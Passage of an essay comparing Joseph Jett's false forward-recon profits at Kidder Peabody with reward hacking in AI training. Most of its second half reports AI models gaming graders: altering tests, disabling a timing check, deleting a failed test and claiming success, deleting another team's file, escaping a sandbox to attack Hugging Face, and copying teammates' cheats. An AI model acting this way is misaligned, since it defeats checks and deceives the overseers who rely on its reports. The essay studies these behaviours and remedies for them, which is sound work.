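Growth in volume would have given a less precise warning. Falkenstein advises firms to recheck a business whenever the face value of its trading grows dramatically. Kidder's repo desk noticed the growth, but the questions that followed did not address whether the profit on an exchange was real.

Waiting for the recons to settle would have removed all the false profit, but only if Kidder tracked each entry or stopped new ones. If the $338.7 million had come from equal daily amounts of 90-day recons, two weeks without a new entry would have taken about $97 million off the ledger. The actual reduction would have been somewhat smaller, because Jett's entries were growing and the newer ones had longer to run.

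Some banks require traders to take two weeks away from their desks for this kind of reason. Jett's absence alone would not have been enough. Kidder would also have had to stop his subordinates, who entered recons on his instructions when he travelled.

### First-day gains under current accounting rules

Accounting standards now deal directly with gains that appear on the day a firm makes a trade. The international standard for financial instruments, IFRS 9, lets a firm recognize a first-day gain only if the firm can support it with a quoted price in an active market for the identical instrument, or with a valuation that uses only observable market data. Otherwise the firm must defer the gain. US standards don't have the same ban, but they require firms to value instruments at the price they could get in an orderly sale.

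These rules mainly prevent firms from booking profits on complex contracts whose value depends on the firms' own assumptions. Strips are simple and have observable prices, so a gain on a real forward sale of strips could pass the international test. But a forward recon was not a contract, so an accountant who knew this would not record a gain under the old or new rules.

A proper valuation would have helped even if the accountants had mistaken the recon for a pair of real forward trades. The table uses the earlier $100 million recon. With borrowing at 3 percent, the competitive forward price is $100.75 million for either the bond or its strips. The figures are in millions of dollars.

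| Side of the recon | Recorded amount due at settlement | Competitive forward price | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strips, sold | 101.97 | 100.75 | +1.22 |
| Bond and accrued interest, bought | 101.97 | 100.75 | −1.22 |
| Both sides | | | 0.00 |

The gain disappears because both valuations use the settlement date and include the bond's accrued interest. If the firm valued only the strips this way, it would still record a false profit of $1.22 million, even though every input would come from the market. The first-day rule therefore works here only if the firm values the whole exchange or recognises that it has no counterparty.

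### The Basel profit test

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has a test that is also called profit attribution. It applies to banks that want to use their own risk models to calculate how much capital a trading desk needs. Over 250 trading days, the bank compares the daily profit its full pricing system calculates for the desk's existing positions with the daily profit its risk model calculates for them. If the two differ too much, the desk must use the regulator's standard formula.

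The test would probably have missed Jett's first-day gains. Both figures start from the positions held at the end of the previous day and leave out new trades, so the comparison would exclude the profit GT created on the first day. The daily shrinkage of older recons might not cause a failure either, because the bank must treat the passage of time the same way in both figures.

A companion test, backtesting, would have had a better chance. The bank counts the days on which a desk loses more than the amount its model predicts losses will stay within on 99 days out of 100. A desk with more than 12 such days in a year can no longer use the model. The bank does the count twice, once with the desk's actual results, which include new trades, and once with the results of its existing positions alone.

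New recons would have hidden the losses in Jett's actual results. But if the bank included the passage of time when it revalued his existing positions, the losses on older recons would have appeared every day. If $338.7 million on the books had come from equal daily amounts of 90-day recons, those losses would have been about $7.4 million a day. Finer's risk measure treated even very large recons as nearly riskless, so a model built on the same view could have reached the limit of 12 within weeks. If the bank left out the passage of time, both tests could have missed the scheme.

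## How far does the case resemble an AI system that exploits a flawed reward?

Developers often train an AI system by rewarding high scores on some measure, and the system sometimes learns to raise the score without doing the work the developers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Jett's recons resembled it in one important way, since they raised the profit by which Kidder judged him but made the firm no money. The analogy fits Kidder's flawed measure better than it fits Jett, because his gains disappeared on their own, he could foresee punishment, and the SEC could ask him under oath what he had known.

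### How training strengthens an exploit

Developers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they use substitutes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives some common ones: user ratings for helpful conversation, and passed tests for working code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually another program, scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring attempts more likely, whether the score came from good work or from an exploit.

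A simplified model shows how a rare exploit can take over. Suppose each round of training changes how often the model uses a strategy according to this rule:

**new share of attempts = old share × average score of that strategy ÷ average score of all attempts**

Suppose also that honest attempts at a hard programming task pass the tests 20 percent of the time, while an exploit that alters the tests always passes. The model at first uses the exploit in 1 percent of its attempts.

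| Rounds of training | Attempts using the exploit | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 36.1% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 89.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 97.5% | 0.6% |

The pass rate rises from about 21 percent to nearly 98 percent, while honest successes almost vanish. Real training takes much smaller steps and can also improve the model's honest work, so the model won't necessarily come to rely on an exploit. But a developer who looked only at the pass rate would see steady progress whether the gains came from honest work or from the exploit.

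This rule would favour neither honest work nor the exploit if both passed equally often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. The model receives six digits and a table for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the full answer has 12 digits. The grader checks only the last two. A model that works out only the last pair and fills in the rest at random earns the same reward as one that works out all six pairs. A model that guesses the whole answer has a one in four chance of passing but only a one in 4,096 chance of being right.

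Reward hacking in a broader sense can also occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models trained to detect pneumonia from labelled chest X-rays. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, so the models partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan. The models did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

Early examples of AI systems exploiting flawed rewards often came from games and simulations. In one, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a substitute measure as unhackable if raising it could never reduce what the designer wanted. They proved that almost no useful measure meets this condition when a system can choose from every possible strategy. Kidder's ledger did not meet the condition, because Jett could raise the profit it showed while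 his desk lost money.

Also in 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained agents on flawed rewards in several simulated settings, including traffic control. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but did worse on the true goal. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly above a certain level of capability.

### Kidder's profit figure as a reward

The table matches the main parts of Jett's scheme with their counterparts in AI training.

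| | Kidder | AI training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Profit in GT and the ledger | The grader's score |
| Goal | Real profit | Working code, for example |
| Exploit | A forward recon | Altering the tests, for example |
| Feedback | A new profit total within 10 to 14 seconds | A score for each attempt |
| Wider opportunity | Any future settlement date, from November 1992 | New tools, permissions or abilities |
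| Result of a high score | Higher pay and promotion | Changes to the model's parameters |

GT's feedback was fast enough for trial and error. Each recon took 12 seconds, so a trader could enter about 300 in an hour and see what each one did to his profit. The SEC commissioners found that Jett discovered how to make the gain larger. He could learn less from real trades, because their results also depended on how the market moved afterwards.

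The November 1992 upgrade made the same exploit much more powerful. For the same bond and amount, Jett's longest recon could gain 29 times as much as the old limit had allowed. The upgrade was more like giving a model a new tool than training a more capable one, because Jett had not become more skilled.

In the last two months of 1992, after the upgrade, the desk's real results fell sharply while its reported profit kept rising. This looks like the pattern Pan and colleagues described, but two months of results from one trading desk aren't enough to establish that the upgrade caused the losses.

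In both cases, exploits may also be more likely when it is harder to succeed legitimately. Jett booked his first forward recons after a bad review, and the commissioners found that he entered fewer new ones when his real trading was profitable. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which some models exploited harder versions of the tasks but not the standard ones.

### How often current models exploit their tests

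METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes several exploits by OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The grader timed the program and compared its answer with the correct one. o3's program found the answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step the grader needed for accurate timing, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

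METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of mainly software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually hacked the reward in every run of one task. METR suggested that this may be because o3 could read the full scoring code in RE-Bench, but that harder tasks or differences in the software running the model could also explain the gap.

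METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores. It knew of only one person who had used the kind of exploit it saw in models. This suggests that a financial incentive and a flawed measure are not enough to make most people cheat, though METR's participants probably had less at stake than a trader at risk of losing his job. They also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, and a few did.

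Exploits can make a model's test scores as misleading as Kidder's profit reports. According to Rogero, in June 2026 the coding company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max to solve a set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of the successful attempts. If so, only 37 percent of the successes showed that Claude could solve the problem itself.

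More recent tests show large differences between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents (systems that act through software instead of only answering questions) cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table shows some of the results.

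| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this ranking mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without filing a report. That agent ignored a boundary while completing its task, whereas Jett's recons were not the work Kidder thought it was paying for.

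More capable models do not consistently cheat more. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend. AISI gave models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack and how, and every model tried to break the rules in some runs. Of three other studies that Rogero compares, two found that more capable models generally cheated more, each with one developer's models as an exception, and the third found the opposite. AISI concluded that a developer's training methods matter a great deal, which also fits the wide range in Gray Swan's results.

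Exploits can spread when agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

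There is no good evidence of similar spread at Kidder. Three traders entered recons on Jett's instructions, but Lynch found that nobody but Jett had knowingly taken part. Kidder's managers showed the whole firm that they accepted Jett's results when they named him Man of the Year. But they didn't know how he had made his profits, so his colleagues could not have learned the exploit from the award.

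Misleading claims of success also occur outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely overstated their success in about 2 percent. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then listed the test conversion as complete. This is closer to Jett's conduct than exploiting a flawed reward alone, because he also gave his managers a false account of where his profits came from.

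### Whether models recognise that an exploit is unwanted

Unlike the boat in the racing game, which had no knowledge of what its designers intended, language models can often describe their designers' intentions accurately. After o3 proposed the exploit in the timed-program task, METR asked whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and o3 answered "no" in all ten trials. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploits were acceptable.

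When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time and often presented them as allowed. Some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules, so AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

Rogero quotes Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in their written reasoning for 72 percent of the exploits in the 2026 benchmark, often treating the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the actions it classed as cheating. In other cases, they considered in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

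An exploit can also be hard to define. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often tried to write code to read stored answers, although there were none it could reach. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training could have produced the habit, but acknowledged that the label was debatable.

These results make simple ignorance an unlikely explanation for at least some exploits. o3 could identify the user's intention and still produce a plan that went against it. Jett similarly knew what a recon was and why GT's gain would disappear. But the model's correct answer to a question does not establish that it used the same knowledge when it acted earlier.

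### What reduces reward hacking

METR tested the simplest remedy, telling o3 not to exploit the scoring. METR added one of four instructions to a programming task, ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to exploit the scoring. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to exploit the scoring |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
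| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

None of the instructions in the table came close to solving the problem for o3 on this task. With 20 runs, a difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so the table doesn't show that any instruction helped or hurt. A warning can name only the exploits its author has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in realistic computing tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, which makes it possible to test whether a general warning also prevents exploits it doesn't describe.

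Rejecting a cheat was not enough to prevent more cheating in Vaid's experiments either. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Showing other agents a rejected exploit teaches them how it works, even if it also warns them against it.

Fixing the measure is more promising. METR suggests that when developers detect an exploit in training, they should repair the scoring code instead of only penalising the model. A penalty can teach the model to avoid the cases the developer recognises while other exploits still earn reward. Kidder could have done the equivalent by making GT record exchanges at no gain, which would have removed the benefit of every forward recon at once.

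This remedy works well only when developers can find and fix most of the flaws. GT's flaw came from a single pricing rule, but a model with access to a computer may have many ways to pass a test. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. The team later found that penalising particular exploit patterns during training reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

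Another method, called inoculation prompting, tries to limit what a model learns from its exploits. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so an exploit no longer goes against their instructions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in training also deceived and sabotaged much more in other situations. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting had more success than this further training.

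Researchers do not fully understand why this works. Rogero notes that it has gaps and that its developers recommend combining it with other protections. Permission would have had a similar effect at Kidder. If the firm had told Jett that he could book gains on forward recons, as he claimed it had, he would not have deceived it by booking them, but the profits would still have been false.

Gray Swan's results suggest developers have made some progress. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, compared with 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5. The results do not show which change in training made the difference, and the rate may be higher outside the 25 scenarios tested.

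### Expiring gains and lasting exploits

GT reversed every gain by the settlement date, so Jett had to keep entering new recons. Most exploits by AI models have no such deadline. If a model passes 1,000 tasks by altering their tests, it keeps those results without altering any more, until somebody finds the exploit and corrects the scores.

The volume of exchanges at Kidder had to keep growing, and Bernstein began to uncover the problem when he saw profit rising with it. An exploit that gives the same score every time produces no similar growth, so it is harder to notice in this respect. If Kidder had stopped all new recons, it would also have seen the false profits disappear within months, whereas a developer who waited would see no change in a model's past scores.

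METR faced a version of this problem when it checked AI models' runs for exploits. On RE-Bench, it could look for implausibly high scores and inspect those runs. On HCAST, no score could exceed 1, so a successful exploit could score the same as a good solution. METR used another AI model to search those runs, then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. When it tried both methods on an earlier model's RE-Bench runs, both found the same two exploits, the AI reviewer alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one.

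Reward hacking can still escalate. Training can make an exploit more common, as in the simplified model above, until the AI system uses it nearly every time. Blocking one exploit can also lead the system to try another. Neither process resembles the arithmetic that required Jett to replace his old gains.

Some AI exploits also affect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The SEC found no comparable harm to Kidder's customers or trading partners.

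### Paying a trader and training a model

A bonus gave Jett a reason to act. He could weigh it against the risk of losing his job, decide to stop, or explain to his managers why he had continued. Economic models of pay based on distorted performance measures assume this kind of choice. But training an AI system does not require it to want the reward or even to represent it. The training algorithm changes the system's parameters after each batch of attempts, making behaviour that scored well more likely.

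The habit can therefore continue after the reward is gone. METR noted that models receive no training reward for their scores on its tests, and took the exploits as evidence of habits from earlier training on similar tasks. Jett, by contrast, would have had little reason to enter a forward recon at a firm that ignored GT's profit figure.

A flawed reward can give an AI model a habit that later models pick up from its outputs, whereas a bonus paid to one trader cannot pass a habit to his successors in this way. OpenAI had a clear example in 2026. It had trained a model with a reward for a "nerdy" personality, and outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher. OpenAI then used some of the resulting outputs to train further models, which also kept mentioning creatures. Rogero's account of the episode holds even if none of the models pursued the reward.

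Some models may nevertheless learn to pursue the score itself. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave versions of o3 different beliefs about what users and graders preferred. When those preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and this tendency grew as training progressed. This is closer to Jett's attention to his profit total, although a preference produced by training still differs from a decision to earn a bonus.

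Kidder's promotions and dismissals resemble AI training more than its bonuses do. A firm that promotes traders with high reported profits and dismisses the rest will end up with more people who report high profits, including any who exploit the measure, even if nobody's character or motives change. But a firm makes such selections a few times a year, while training can repeat them over many thousands of attempts.

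Punishment also works differently for a trader and a model. A trader can foresee a ban or a fine and change his conduct to avoid it. A penalty for an exploit in training works by changing the model, whether or not the model could have foreseen it. Developers can also retrain the model, restrict its tools or withdraw it. These measures may prevent further exploits without holding the model responsible for earlier ones.

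### What would count as intent

Securities law gave the SEC a standard for judging Jett's state of mind, and the commissioners relied on his testimony and conduct to find that he met it. Researchers have no settled equivalent for judging an AI model.

Some of the evidence about a model looks similar to the evidence about Jett. A model can answer questions about its actions, write out its reasoning and give a false account of its results. But its answers may not describe the process that produced those actions, and AISI found the written reasoning incomplete. Jett's testimony was not fully reliable either, but the SEC judge could compare it with Jett's memoranda, his diary and his colleagues' recollections, and could consider what an experienced trader would ordinarily know.

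o3's openness also makes the comparison awkward. METR found that o3 usually described its exploits accurately, and a comment in the timed-program solution explained that the program would return the grader's own answer. Jett let colleagues see his exchanges, but he did not tell them that the entries themselves created his profits. If intent to deceive requires an attempt to make somebody believe something false, o3's comment is evidence against it, even though the program was built to produce a false measurement. The agent that deleted a failed test and reported success is a stronger candidate.

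Researchers can put the same model in the same situation repeatedly and change a single detail, which the SEC could not do with Jett. METR varied the instructions, and Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Such experiments can show what a model's behaviour depends on more directly than testimony can. They cannot by themselves establish whether the model meant to deceive anyone, because researchers would first have to agree on what intent to deceive means for a system whose behaviour comes from training.
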